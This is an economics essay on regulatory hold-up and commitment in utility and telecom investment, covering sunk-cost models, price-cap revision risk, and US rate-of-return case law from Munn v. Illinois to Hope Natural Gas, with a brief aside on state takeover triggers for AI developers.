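# Regulatory hold-up and commitment in utility and telecom investment

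## Why a state is tempted to break its promise once the investment is made

Regulatory hold-up arises when a company has to spend heavily on things it cannot take back, such as pipes, cables or power stations, and a government controls the price the company may charge afterwards. Before construction, the government has good reason to promise a fair return. After construction, it can cut the price, and the company will usually keep serving its customers because closing would not recover the money. Economists use the term both for the price cut and for cases where investors expect the cut and never build.

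The remedy, where one exists, is commitment, meaning an arrangement that prevents, or at least deters, the government from breaking its word later. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, Levy and Spiller (1994) compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom and concluded that long-term investment does not happen without such commitment. The same reasoning applies wherever a state holds a power over a company and has promised not to use it yet. A law allowing the takeover of an AI developer would be one example.

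### One company, one network

A company that lays a water network in a city cannot recover its money by leaving, because digging up the pipes would cost more than they would sell for. Such spending, on assets worth far less in any other use, is called a sunk investment.

*Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process* (Blackman and Zeckhauser, 1992) gives an example in which a network costs 700 to build and each unit of service then costs 10 to supply. The number of units customers buy is 100 minus the price. To break even, the company must charge about 18.6, and it then sells about 81 units. Of that price, 10 covers the cost of supplying the unit and 8.6 goes toward the cost of the network. Over all the units sold, the 8.6 adds up to 700. This 700 is the quasi-rent, the amount an existing asset earns above the minimum needed to keep it running.

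Now the pipes are in the ground and the regulator sets the price at 10. The company loses its whole 700 but keeps operating, since the price still covers the cost of supplying each unit. Customers' surplus (the value they get from the service beyond what they pay) rises from 3,313 to 4,050, a gain of 737, which is 37 more than the company loses. The extra 37 comes from water that costs 10 to supply and that people would have bought at 12 or 15, but not at the earlier, higher price. So even a regulator who cares equally about the company and its customers has a reason to cut the price.

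A company that can do this arithmetic in advance will not invest. Customers then get nothing, instead of the 3,313 they would have gained from a kept promise. They have the greatest need for limits that stop the regulator from breaking its promise.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best policy to announce is no longer the best to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed it in 1977. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), written when they won the economics prize, gives the example of a government that promises a tax cut to firms that invest, then withdraws it after they have invested. Even a policymaker who wants exactly what the citizens want may face this temptation, because the price has to be high enough to attract the company before construction but not afterwards.

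A company can be held up even if it isn't overcharging anyone. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press leased to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The rent covers $1,500 of running costs and $4,000 of the cost of the press, leaving the owner no profit. The next-best customer would pay $3,500, so the publisher can push the rent down almost to that level and still keep the press, taking nearly $2,000 a day from the owner. With no second customer nearby, the amount at risk rises to $3,000, because the owner's only alternative is to move the press elsewhere. The owner of a buried network is even more exposed, because the network can't be moved.

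### Why utilities, and not steel mills

Many industries make large sunk investments and manage with ordinary contract and property law. Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, argue that utilities are especially exposed because they combine sunk assets, economies of scale and mass consumption. A company whose assets are sunk will keep operating even at a price too low to repay its investment. Economies of scale make one network per street cheaper than two, so each town has few suppliers, and any of them can look like a monopolist whose prices should be cut. Nearly every voter is also a customer, so politicians care a great deal about the bill.

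A steel mill is about as hard to move as a water main, but the market has room for many mills and hardly anyone outside the trade knows what steel costs, so forcing the price down wins no elections. Spiller (2011), in *Transaction Cost Regulation*, adds the example of a city newspaper, which has strong economies of scale and many readers. Its owner has much less to fear from the state because the computers can be sold and the presses moved. Exporters are protected for a different reason, which is that lower prices for foreigners don't please voters at home. However, Spiller points out in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* that a government can still impose discriminatory taxes on exporters.

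Some utilities are more exposed than others. *Government Opportunism and the Provision of Water* (Spiller and Savedoff, 2013) uses American figures from the 1990s in which operating costs were about 10 percent of total costs for water companies, 32 percent for gas and over 57 percent for electricity. A government can therefore cut the price of water very far before the company would rather stop supplying it.

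Utility bills have become an election issue in the United States. Mikie Sherrill won the governorship of New Jersey on a promise to tackle utility costs and froze electric rates on her first day in office, according to Warren (2026), in *NJ Gov. Sherrill warns utilities to keep rates stable*. In December 2026 she called the utilities' case for repairs compelling and their case for investors' returns doubtful, adding that "you shouldn't be making a billion dollars at the end of the day." *Inside the 'pressure cooker'* (Howland, 2026) reports that after the November elections the president of the national association of utility regulators told colleagues that new leaders and customers were questioning the foundations of their approach. None of this is hold-up yet, since trimming inflated requests is part of a regulator's job. But investors have to guess whether future cuts will be legitimate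 or hold-up. *Utility sector outlook deteriorates on affordability concerns* (Howland, 2026) reports a warning from the ratings agency Fitch that political pressure could endanger timely cost recovery in a year when American utilities expected to spend $240 billion.

### Taking the value and leaving the title

The government in the example can take the value of the company's investment without seizing its assets. It can refuse the next few price increases while wages and material costs rise, or it can raise the company's costs by ordering unprofitable extensions, imposing fines for poor quality or telling the company whom to hire. Any of these measures may have a legitimate purpose. After each one, the company keeps operating because it would lose more by stopping. By the time revenue covers only running costs, the government has taken the whole value of the network, although the company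 still owns it and still supplies water. Lawyers use the term "indirect expropriation" for taking an asset's value through prices, taxes or obligations while the owner keeps the title. Spiller and Tommasi judge it to have been more common in the developing world than open seizure.

San Francisco cut its payments to its water company after the company had invested in the network. In Spiller's account, which draws on a history by the economist Scott Masten, the city agreed in 1882 to pay $2.50 a month per fire hydrant, and raised this to $5.00 in 1895 in return for larger pipes and a longer network. From 1898, the city reduced the payment in stages to $1.75, which the company called a breach of trust. The Argentine province of Tucumán granted a water concession in 1995, then pressed for lower tariffs through means ranging from decrees and regulatory rulings to press releases and letters from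 the ombudsman. It ended the concession two years after granting it.

The temptation remains under public ownership. Ministers can hold down a state water company's prices just as easily as a private company's. Spiller and Savedoff argue that the state company's managers respond by spending the cash, for instance on surplus staff, before anyone can take it.

Borrowing does not protect the investment either. A price of 10 would bankrupt a company that had borrowed its 700, but Spiller and Tommasi explain why this would not deter the government. Bankruptcy transfers the network from the shareholders to the lenders, and the water supply continues. The pipes have no other use, so the lenders, like the shareholders before them, would rather operate at 10 than close. They recover only the part of the loan that matches assets they could sell elsewhere, such as trucks and offices. Lenders who understand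 this will not finance the rest.

### What holds a government back

Many utilities have nevertheless earned their return for decades, so something must restrain governments, and part of it is reputation. A government that breaks its promise to one company frightens the others, who delay their own projects or ask for more money up front. Blackman and Zeckhauser describe the public's future needs as a hostage, because while the city is growing and needs new mains every year, the company can respond to a broken promise by refusing to build them.

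The prospect of losing future investment restrains a government only while there is more investment to come. If everyone can foresee the last big investment, the company will not make it, because the government will have nothing to lose by breaking its promise afterward. The investment before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier one, back to the present. A long pause in building has much the same effect. Blackman and Zeckhauser think American electricity suffered from this in the 1970s and 1980s, when utilities had overestimated demand and needed little new capital for several years. In telecommunications, demand was rising and costs were falling, so the regulators' promises looked safer.

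The other restraint is that, to cut the price, a government may have to defy a court or bypass its own hearings, which damages rules it depends on elsewhere. Where the executive controls regulation and judges seldom review its decisions, this damage is slight. Spiller and Savedoff expect the temptation to be greatest in such places, especially when ministers face a close election, because the price cut wins votes now and the pipes start leaking later, when someone else is in office. Levy and Spiller study such differences between countries in their work on "institutional endowment", their term for the political, judicial, administrative and social conditions in which a country regulates.

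### How investors protect themselves

Underinvestment is hard to observe because it consists of things nobody built, but there are signs of it, such as a nervous company picking projects that pay back quickly and spending as little as it can on maintenance. The private electricity company in La Paz, Bolivia, had a licence that expired in 1990, and talks on a new one were due to start in 1984. Spiller reports that the company essentially stopped investing in generation and distribution from 1984. This must have looked like a success at the time, because its customers had the lowest average electricity prices in the country.

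Investors may also choose equipment that is less tied to one location, even if it costs more or works less well. Spiller and Tommasi cite the private telephone companies that rushed into Eastern Europe and built mobile networks before fixed lines, which left customers to buy part of the equipment, the handsets, themselves. This evidence is weaker now than it was in 2004, because mobile telephony went on to spread in countries with dependable regulators too.

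Investors can also protect themselves by demanding high prices at the start, but this is self-defeating because high prices make a later cut more popular. Argentina raised telephone charges well beyond international levels before selling its telephone companies. After the sale, the government broke its promise to index the charges, but the companies stayed profitable because the charges had started so high.

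Low prices can then become self-perpetuating, because they lead to poor service, and people who get poor service refuse to pay more for it. Spiller and Savedoff found that in Honduras and Peru, the mere suggestion that water reform would raise rates was enough to stop it. Chile managed to raise rates substantially, perhaps helped by a subsidy for poorer households' water bills.

Rich countries have a milder version of this problem. In *Infrastructure investment and regulation*, a summary of their research for Microeconomic Insights, Claire Lim and Ali Yurukoglu estimate that if American regulators could fully commit to future returns, the capital of electricity distribution companies would be about 60 percent larger and power outages 18 percent lower. These figures are simulations from a model fitted to data for 1990 to 2011, so they depend on its assumptions about how regulators and utilities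 behave. Even half that effect would be large for a country with long-established courts and settled procedures.

### The danger on the other side

Companies also exploit their position, which is a reason for the state not to bind itself for good. Klein and colleagues observe that the owner of the printing press can invent breakdowns and demand a higher rent from a publisher who has a paper to get out and no other press. Utilities know their own costs better than any regulator and can withhold that information. A guarantee can also make them lazy. American electric utilities lose about 7 percent of the power they buy before it reaches customers, and since regulators let them pass on nearly all of the cost of the lost power, Lim and Yurukoglu see little reason for managers to reduce the loss.

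A promise that nobody can ever change locks such habits in and becomes less suitable as conditions shift. Chile's electricity law of 1982 fixed the real return used for retail tariffs at 10 percent, regardless of interest rates. If a new technology halves a company's costs, shareholders keep the whole gain under a rigid price rule. A court can enforce a promise that adjusts to circumstances only if it can verify those circumstances, and often it cannot. Spiller and Tommasi conclude that rigid rules are worth their drawbacks when politicians' disagreements over an issue are more extreme than the economic and technical shocks likely to affect it. Early utility regulation fitted that description fairly well, because it was mostly a fight over who pays.

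The same problem would arise under a conditional takeover regime for AI developers, which is a law or contract that lets the state take control of a company once stated conditions hold. The condition, or trigger, might be that a model has reached some dangerous level of ability. Officials could apply the regime early, either by using the power before the trigger has occurred or by stretching the trigger's meaning to fit the facts. The developer spends first, on data centres, training and staff, and officials decide afterwards whether the trigger has occurred. By then the state could gain control of a working system without having paid what it cost to create. Officials might also win concessions just by hinting that the trigger was close. A developer that expects this has the same reasons as the water company to invest less, or to invest where the state cannot reach. The parallel is imperfect,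 because an owner can resell chips but not a water main, and because the state's motive would more likely be security than cheap service. Rigid promises would still cause trouble, and probably more of it, because AI changes much faster than water supply does. If nobody could revise the trigger, the state might lack the power to act in an emergency that the drafters had not foreseen.

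## How the risk of a rule change alters investment

How much an investor holds back depends on how soon the government is likely to be able to change the terms and on what it would gain by changing them. *Price cap regulation with limited commitment* (Bouvard and Jullien, 2025) models how the two are linked. A company builds and runs a network, and a regulator that cares only about customers caps the price. Chances to change the cap come at random dates, at a yearly rate called the revision hazard, λ (lambda). The average wait is 1/λ years, so a λ of 0.10 means ten years and a λ of 0.02 means fifty. Nothing else in the model is uncertain. Demand is constant and no better technology arrives, so any shortfall in investment must come from the regulator's freedom to change the cap.

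### The price that covers the risk

Each unit of equipment delivers one unit of service. It costs C to install and c a year to run, and it wears out at a yearly rate δ (delta), so replacing what wears out takes another δC a year. Investors want a yearly return of r on the C they have put in. If the cap never changes, the company breaks even at a price of

c + (r + δ)C.

If C = 100, c = 5, r = 8 percent and δ = 5 percent, the price is 18, made up of 5 for running costs, 5 for replacement and 8 for the investors. Telecom regulators call this price long-run incremental cost. Britain introduced it in 1995, and the United States and the European Union later adopted it.

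Valuing a unit's future earnings also gives a price of 18, and makes the next step easier. When its output sells at 18, a new unit earns 13 a year more than it costs to run. That margin shrinks by 5 percent a year as the unit wears out, and investors discount it by a further 8 percent a year, so the stream is worth 13/0.13 = 100, the cost of the unit.

Now suppose the company expects the regulator to cut the price to 5 at the first opportunity and leave it there. Each year the margin may now end altogether, with probability of roughly λ, and the stream is worth the margin divided by r + δ + λ. To recover C, the company needs a price of

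c + (r + δ + λ)C.

The company needs a price of 20 at λ = 0.02 and 28 at λ = 0.10. The extra λC works like an insurance premium. A company with a 10 percent chance each year of losing something worth 100 has to collect 10 a year to cover that risk. A rule that compensated it for half the loss would halve the premium. A λ of 0.10 raises the required price by as much as an increase in investors' required return from 8 to 18 percent. A price set at correctly calculated long-run incremental cost will therefore still be too low for a company that expects a squeeze.

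Simply paying the premium also increases what the regulator can take. Cutting the price from 18 to 5 saves customers 13 a year on each existing unit, which over the unit's remaining life is worth 13/(r + δ) = 100, the same as the sunk cost. Cutting it from 28 to 5 is worth 23/0.13, or about 177. Bouvard and Jullien treat λ as fixed, so in their model a higher price does not make a revision come sooner. In politics it may well do so, as the Argentine telephone companies found with their high opening charges.

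### What the cut costs later

The cut saves customers 100 per unit, but the company then keeps running its existing equipment without replacing any of it, so service shrinks by 5 percent a year. The regulator has only two prices worth considering: 18, the lowest at which the company invests, and 5, the lowest at which it operates. Any price in between stops investment without giving customers the full saving.

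The regulator's decision can be close. In the demand curve that Blackman and Zeckhauser used, the quantity customers buy is 100 minus the price. At a price of 18, customers buy 82 units and get a surplus of 3,362 a year, which is worth 42,025 if it continues forever and is discounted at 8 percent. If the regulator permanently cuts the price to 5, the surplus rises to 4,428 a year but then shrinks as the network does, and its total discounted value is 41,245. A regulator who has only one chance to revise the cap, and must live with the result, therefore keeps the price at 18, although the difference in value is less than 2 percent.

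If the equipment is durable enough, breaking the promise becomes worth more than keeping it. When equipment wears out at 2 percent a year instead of 5, the break-even price drops to 15 and customers want 85 units. Keeping the promise is then worth 45,156 and breaking it 50,646, because customers get decades of cheap service before the network runs down. With these numbers, breaking the promise is worth more once the depreciation rate falls below about 4.6 percent. The owner of a buried pipe therefore has more to fear from a broken promise than the owner of electronics that need replacing every few years, even if both have spent the same amount.

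### Staying small to stay safe

The company can limit the regulator's temptation to cut the price by building less. While many customers are still waiting for service, the regulator needs the company to keep building, but once everyone is served, it can rely on the existing network. Bouvard and Jullien show that the regulator keeps the price if the network is no larger than a threshold size, K*, and cuts it if the network is larger. For the network that wears out at 2 percent a year, K* is about 68 units, while demand is 85. A company that stops at 68 can earn its normal return indefinitely, while one that builds all 85 loses its margin at the revision. The company therefore stops at 68 and turns customers away. In this version of the model, the regulator can make only one revision, and the company builds the rest afterward.

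To get the company to build all 85 units despite the risk, the regulator would have to add more than the premium λC to the break-even price. That premium only makes the risky plan as good as building nothing, and the company can do better by staying small and safe. At λ = 0.005, which means an average wait of 200 years for the rule change, the price would have to be about 17.8: 15 to break even, 0.5 for the risk, and 2.3 to make it worth giving up safety. Customers would be slightly worse off at that price than with the shortage, so the regulator accepts the shortage. Once λ passes about 0.01, no price would get the company to build all 85 units, because each price increase drives away customers faster than it compensates the company for the risk.

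Real regulators revise prices again and again, and this makes matters worse. A regulator who can reverse a cut has more reason to try one. It can give customers a few years at 5, then restore 18 at the next opportunity before the network has run down very far. The more often such opportunities come, the cheaper the experiment. With repeated revisions, the company can safely build for everyone only if

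(v − c) / ((r + δ)C) ≥ ((r + δ + λ) / δ)²,

where v is the most that any customer would pay. The left side compares the value of the service to the keenest customer, net of running costs, with the yearly cost of the capital. In the original example, with equipment that wears out at 5 percent a year and v = 100, it is 95/13, or 7.3. The right side is 6.76 even when λ is zero, and it reaches 7.3 when λ is about 0.005. So the company builds all 82 units only if it expects the regulator to get a chance to revise less than once in 190 years or so. For equipment that wears out at 2 percent, the left side is 9.5 and the right side at least 25, and the condition never holds.

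When the condition fails by a modest amount, the company builds less, and the price stays at 18. At λ = 0.02 it builds about 75 units, and customers lose less than 1 percent of their surplus. At λ = 0.10 it builds about 43 units, and they lose 23 percent. These estimates are low because Bouvard and Jullien assume that the customers who go without are those who value the service least. If the shortage fell on customers at random, the losses would be 9 and 48 percent.

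The investment shortfall doesn't show up in a company's accounts, because the price never moves, the company earns a normal return and the regulator keeps its word. Lim and Yurukoglu therefore needed a model to estimate the shortfall in American electricity distribution. Bouvard and Jullien mention that requiring a company to serve a minimum number of customers would ease the shortfall, but they don't explore the idea. The requirement would presumably have to come with a higher price, since a company forced to grow past the size at which it is safe from a price cut would expect one.

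### High prices followed by neglect

In another outcome of the model, the regulator pays the company to build for everyone, although both know that a price cut is coming. The price starts above c + (r + δ + λ)C. At the next revision the regulator cuts it to the running cost, investment stops and the network decays. At the first revision after capacity has fallen to the threshold, the regulator raises the price again and the company rebuilds.

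Bouvard and Jullien prove that this cycle can arise when equipment is very durable and revisions are rare. With the numbers used here, the equipment must wear out at less than about 0.8 percent a year, which fits tunnels and reservoirs better than electronics. Customers alternate between paying too much and getting worsening service, while the company earns more than a normal return on average. The regulator's inability to commit costs customers money, because a regulator that could bind itself would get the same network at a lower price.

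Bouvard and Jullien could not fully work out what happens at intermediate values of λ. The timing of revisions in their model is also artificial. Regulators often reopen a price because a cheaper technology has appeared, and customers may gain from that kind of revision, as they acknowledge. The telecom operator Orange helped fund the research, which doesn't affect the algebra but is worth knowing because operators like the conclusion.

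### If investors remember

In this model, the company's decisions depend only on the present cap and the present size of its network. If the regulator restores the price after a cut, the company starts building again as though the cut had never happened. In an older model, from *Trigger Price Regulation* (Salant and Woroch, 1992), the regulator and the company instead deal with each other indefinitely and base their behaviour on the past. If either departs from the efficient plan, the regulator cuts the price to operating cost and the company curtails investment. Economists call this a trigger strategy.

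In the harshest version, the company never invests again after a broken promise. The regulator can then no longer take a few years of low prices and repair the damage later, so its choice is once more between 42,025 for keeping the price at 18 and 41,245 for cutting it. It keeps the price, and the company builds all 82 units. λ no longer affects the result, because the regulator doesn't want to use the opportunities it gets to cut the price. For the regulator to keep its promise, the promised service, continued for ever, must be worth more to customers than a low price on a network that nobody will renew.

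Salant and Woroch find that the result comes close to the best possible plan when interest rates are low enough and capital depreciates fast enough. Similarly, in the worked example, if officials discount the future at 12 percent instead of 8 while the company's costs stay the same, breaking the promise is worth more to them (30,542) than keeping it (28,017). Ministers facing a close election may discount the future even more steeply.

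The regulator may not believe the threat. Once the cut has happened, a permanent freeze leaves customers worse off and gains the company nothing, so both have reason to want investment to resume. A regulator who expects to be forgiven has the same incentives as in the model without memory. Blackman and Zeckhauser compare a regulator in this position to a government that has defaulted on its debt and needs to borrow again. Repaying the old debt would be expensive and probably wouldn't restore the government's reputation, so it offers new lenders a different kind of security.

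One such safeguard is to build in smaller steps. A regulator is less tempted to seize a $50 million gas turbine than a $1 billion nuclear plant, and because the next turbine is due sooner, the penalty for cheating also comes sooner. Blackman and Zeckhauser also favour having the regulator decide before the money is spent, for instance by approving the results of an auction for new power supplies. A regulator who has approved the winning bid will find it awkward to call the purchase imprudent later.

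Voters can also choose a regulator who doesn't want to cut the price. In Blackman and Zeckhauser's game, where the network costs 700, a regulator who can make a binding promise will set the same break-even price whether it favours customers or wants the greatest total benefit. Without a binding promise, the outcome depends on whom the regulator favours. If it is devoted to customers, no network gets built. A regulator devoted to the industry would set the monopoly price of 55, leaving customers a surplus of about 1,013, which is less than a third of what they would get with a kept promise but more than they would get with no network. Voters would do better still with a regulator who leans only somewhat towards the company. But they would then have to let the regulator work without interference for the life of the network, despite being tempted to complain about the bill every month.

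### When a bad year looks like a broken promise

A company can punish a regulator for breaking its word only if it can tell that this has happened. A low return shows that it has when demand is steady, but may just reflect a bad year when demand or costs fluctuate.

*The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1994) models a utility with random demand and a regulator tempted to underpay for past investment. It compares rules by the range of conditions under which each can sustain efficient investment. In the model, rate-of-return regulation sustains efficient investment over a wider range when it is backed by a constitutional commitment to an adequate return on prudent investment. Rate-of-return regulation also does so over a wider range than regulation of the price alone.

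Bouvard and Jullien describe this commitment as obliging the regulator to pay a fair rate, but only on capacity that customers use. This limit helps explain why the rule lasts. The regulator cannot take the value of plant in use, so it has less to gain by breaking the rule. Customers also don't have to pay for idle plant in a slump, when they would resent it most.

Suppose a unit with a capital cost of 13 a year stands idle in half of all years. A regulator could pay 13 every year, or 26 in the busy years and nothing in the others. Investors who can spread their risks get the same average either way. *Regulation Games*, an earlier working paper by Gilbert and Newbery, shows that policies that sustain efficient investment and leave no excess profit on average have to underpay for capital in some circumstances. A low return in a slump therefore does not prove hold-up. The test is whether the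 regulator later allows the 26, which will look like profiteering to anyone who overlooks the earlier slump.

American regulators have sometimes let utilities make up for poor returns in bad years with higher returns in good ones, without announcing it. Blackman and Zeckhauser argue that customers protest loudly at large price increases but seldom notice when a price fails to fall. Between 1984 and 1987 the wholesale price of gas fell by $1.08 per thousand cubic feet, but household prices fell by only $0.58, and the utilities kept about $4.9 billion. The real return on new electricity plant was −3.4 percent in 1976–80, when household rates were rising by 11.5 percent a year, and 6.0 percent in 1982–87, when increases were much smaller. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the good years fully repaid the bad ones. The arrangement also distorts consumption, because people pay too little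 when power is expensive to produce and too much when it is cheap.

Vogelsang (2010), in *Incentive Regulation, Investments and Technological Change*, contrasts Gilbert and Newbery's favourable result on paying only for plant in use with the economist Balázs Égert's view that this test adds uncertainty and so discourages investment. The rule offers little protection if officials can redefine what counts as useful after construction. Vogelsang also doubts that regulators can commit themselves for the whole life of a network. He recommends setting prices somewhat above the bare minimum and updating them periodically against the company's actual costs and returns.

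### Why a company may wait even if the regulator is fair

Uncertainty about the rules can delay investment even when nobody intends to take advantage of the company. If an investment cannot be undone, a company that waits for a decision on the rules can still choose not to invest. *Regulating Infrastructure* (Guthrie 2005), a survey of research on regulation and investment, treats this interplay of timing, irreversibility and risk as central to the subject.

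Suppose the price today is 20, and a review next year will set it permanently at either 28 or 12, with equal chances. The average is still 20, and a unit built now is worth about 115 against its cost of 100, so building looks profitable. But a company that waits can build only if the price is set at 28, where each unit brings a profit of about 77, and avoid a loss of about 46 per unit if it is set at 12. A 50% chance of making 77 a year from now is worth about 36 today, more than twice the profit of 15 from building at once. A sensible company therefore waits, and customers go without the added service for a year.

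The company in Bouvard and Jullien's model deliberately underinvests for a different reason, which is to avoid tempting the regulator. It would learn nothing by waiting a year, because the risk will be the same next year. When companies are waiting for a decision, a government can end the delay by deciding sooner, but an early decision does little for a company that expects the government to reverse it.

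A price cap can also discourage investment by removing the best outcomes and leaving the worst. If market conditions rather than a review moved the price between 28 and 12, the company's margin would be 23 or 7, an average of 15, which is above the 13 it needs. With the price capped at 20, the margin would be 15 or 7, an average of 11, and the company would not build. Vogelsang thinks that regulators who set charges from cost models probably allow too little for such risks.

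Under older American rate-of-return regulation, waiting to invest mattered less. Guthrie explains that customers bore the risk and the company could, at least in principle, count on recovering its costs, so it had little reason to want to reverse an investment. Price caps and competition moved the risk to shareholders. Even so, the two main studies of American telephone companies found more investment in modern equipment under price caps and similar schemes than under rate-of-return regulation. Vogelsang suggests that the American schemes were fairly generous to begin with. That would fit the formulas, since a company can accept some risk of revision if the price compensates for it.

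Guthrie cites an estimate by the economist Jerry Hausman that regulatory indecision delayed mobile telephones in the United States by seven to ten years and cost consumers $31–50 billion a year in 1994 dollars, though other economists have criticised his method. Settling a rule can encourage investment. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission announced that telephone companies would not have to lease new fibre networks to their rivals, and in March 2004 an appeals court upheld that part of its decision. The companies soon announced more investment in their local networks. The same ruling struck down the commission's plan to keep other parts of the network open to rivals, so the fibre exemption may not have been the only reason.

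## The American regulatory compact and the right to a fair return

American utility commissions reopen prices every few years. In Bouvard and Jullien's model, companies facing such frequent revisions would build far too little, yet private investors have financed most of the country's electricity and telephone networks. The regulatory compact partly explains this. It is the understanding that a utility serves everyone at controlled prices and in exchange may earn a fair return on prudent investment.

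In *Deregulatory Takings*, Sidak and Spulber (1996) write that the company's duties under the regulatory compact include extending the network to all customers, meeting quality standards and keeping capacity ready for customers who have left but may return. The company also cannot withdraw a service at will. In exchange, the state limits entry by competitors and lets the company charge enough to cover its costs, including a return for investors. Customers get service at a price the company cannot raise on its own, but they give up the chance to buy from a cheaper newcomer.

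The compact's promise to investors is looser than the duties it imposes. Blackman and Zeckhauser point out that statutes typically offer only an "opportunity to earn" a fair return on prudent investment, and that courts give regulators wide discretion over the details.

### What a rate case decides

A commission turns the compact into money in a rate case, a hearing that settles how much the company may collect from customers in a year:

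allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the assets on which the commission allows the company to earn a return. If the company in the earlier example has $100 million of plant, its allowed revenue is $18 million: $5 million for running costs, $5 million for depreciation and $8 million for an 8 percent return. After a year of depreciation, the rate base falls to $95 million and the return to $7.6 million, unless the company has invested more.

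To set the rate of return, the commission averages what the company pays its lenders and what it must offer shareholders. In 1983, Pennsylvania's commission allowed Duquesne Light, an electric utility whose debt cost 9.42 percent, to earn 16.14 percent on its shareholders' money and 11.64 percent overall.

A commission that wants a lower price can refuse to count some of the plant (a disallowance) or lower the rate of return. Disallowing $10 million of the plant in the example costs the company $1.3 million in the first year, $0.8 million in return and $0.5 million in depreciation. Cutting the return from 8 to 6.7 percent costs it the same amount, and few customers or shareholders could tell an unfairly low estimate of the cost of capital from an honest one. A legal limit on regulators therefore has to cover both methods.

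### From the polls to the courts

At first, investors had almost no legal protection against low regulated prices. In the early 1870s, Midwestern farmers were angry about the prices that railroads and grain elevators charged, and Illinois capped the elevators' prices. Munn, a Chicago elevator owner, argued that the cap deprived him of property without due process of law. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld the cap by seven votes to two. It reasoned that an owner whose business affects the whole community must accept public control, and that an owner who thinks the legislature has abused this power should turn to the voters. The ruling left the state free to set practically any price.

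Justice Field dissented. He accepted price controls on ferries, bridges and turnpikes because their owners held a special privilege from the state and had in effect agreed to its conditions, but the state had given Munn no such privilege. Field was describing something close to the compact, although he used it to argue that the state had no power over the prices of businesses outside it.

Voters and legislators did provide some protection. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) write in their edition of *Munn v. State of Illinois* that state legislatures had repealed most of these price laws by the late 1870s without any order from federal judges. The Court also changed its position, warning in 1886 that the power to regulate is not a power to destroy and requiring judges in 1890 to review whether rates were reasonable.

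In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the Court used this power of review to strike down a Nebraska law that cut local rail freight charges by an average of 29.5 percent. According to the opinion, which Gillman and colleagues reprint in part, local freight that earned the Burlington railroad $100 in one year cost at least $76.24 to carry. Under the new law, the same freight would have earned $70.50, a loss of at least $5.74 before investors received anything. This was harsher than the price cut in Blackman and Zeckhauser's water example, where the reduced price still covered running costs.

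The Court held that a company may ask for a fair return on the "fair value" of the property it uses for the public. States could still set rates, but judges now had final authority over them. In assessing fair value, judges were to consider the original cost, the present cost of construction, the market value of the company's shares and bonds, its likely earnings and anything else that seemed relevant. The Court did not explain how much weight each item should get. The test was also partly circular, because the value of a railroad's shares depends on the rates it can charge.

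Judicial control was tightest in *Bluefield Water Works v. Public Service Commission* (1923). West Virginia's commission had valued a water company's property at $460,000 and allowed it a 6 percent return, or $27,600 a year. The company's engineer valued the waterworks at $900,000 because construction prices had nearly doubled between 1915 and 1920. The Supreme Court found both the commission's valuation and the 6 percent too low. It held that a utility has a right to the return that businesses of similar risk are earning in the same region at the same time, but not to the profits of a speculative venture. The return should also be high enough to let the company raise money. Judges were to form their own view of the facts as well as the law, so a commission could lose simply because a court preferred another engineer's estimate.

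### The result instead of the method

The Court gave most of that discretion back to regulators in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944). The commission had ordered Hope, a subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey, to cut its interstate charges by at least $3.6 million a year. It calculated a rate base of $33.7 million from the actual cost of the pipelines and wells, less depreciation, and allowed a return of 6.5 percent. This came to $2.19 million a year, compared with the $5.8 million Hope was earning. Hope wanted at least 8 percent on a rate base of $66 million, which was based on the cost of rebuilding the system.

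The Court upheld the order and stopped asking whether the commission had valued the property correctly. It held that flaws in the method do not matter if the total effect of an order is reasonable, and that a company challenging an order must show convincingly that the consequences are unjust. The Court decided the case under a federal natural gas statute but added that the Constitution requires no more than the statute does.

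Investors were still protected by a standard based on the company's finances. Revenue should cover operating costs, interest and dividends. Shareholders should earn about what they could in other businesses of similar risk, and the company should be able to attract new capital. Hope easily met this standard. It had already earned nearly seven times the total investment in the company, and it paid a 7.5 percent dividend in 1942, when the lower rates applied for about half the year. The case therefore did not test how low a commission could set rates, and the Court expressly left open when it might allow a lower return.

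Hope's standard suits the problem of sunk investment better than fair value did. Under Hope, a judge asks whether the company can still raise money, and customers lose the benefit of that ability when a regulator breaks its promise. But the standard does not fully protect past investment, because a company can often raise money for its next project even after losing everything it spent on the last one.

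### Who pays for a plant that never runs

Commissions use two tests to decide whether an investment belongs in the rate base. Under the prudent investment test, the company recovers what it spent if the decision was reasonable given what its managers knew at the time. Under the "used and useful" test, it earns a return only on property that is serving customers.

The used-and-useful test appears in *San Diego Land v. Jasper* (1903), where the Supreme Court described a California statute that valued waterworks by the property "actually used and useful." *The Prudent Investment Test in the 1980s* (Burns 1985) traces the prudence test to the Massachusetts commission, which was using it by 1914. Justice Brandeis made the prudence test widely known in 1923. He argued that the state takes the use of the owners' capital, so it owes them a return on the money they prudently invested, regardless of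 the property's current sale value or replacement cost.

The prudence test protects a company from hindsight, but it can leave customers paying for a power station that never produces electricity. The used-and-useful test gives managers a stronger reason to avoid building too much, but it makes investors pay for bad luck as well as bad judgment. Either test can work if investors know the rule before they invest. If they expect a tenth of prudent spending to be left out of the rate base, then for the plant in the earlier example they need an allowed return of about 9.4 percent on the rest, instead of 8 percent on everything. If the commission adopts the stricter test only after they have built at 8 percent, they lose a tenth of their money without having received the higher return that would compensate them for that risk.

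The loss is worse if the commission can choose a test for each plant. Suppose a company builds two plants for $100 million each, and one turns out to be worth $140 million and the other $60 million. The rate base is $200 million if the commission values both plants at cost or both at current value. If it values the good plant at cost and the bad one at current value, the rate base is only $160 million, and the yearly return at 8 percent drops from $16 million to $12.8 million.

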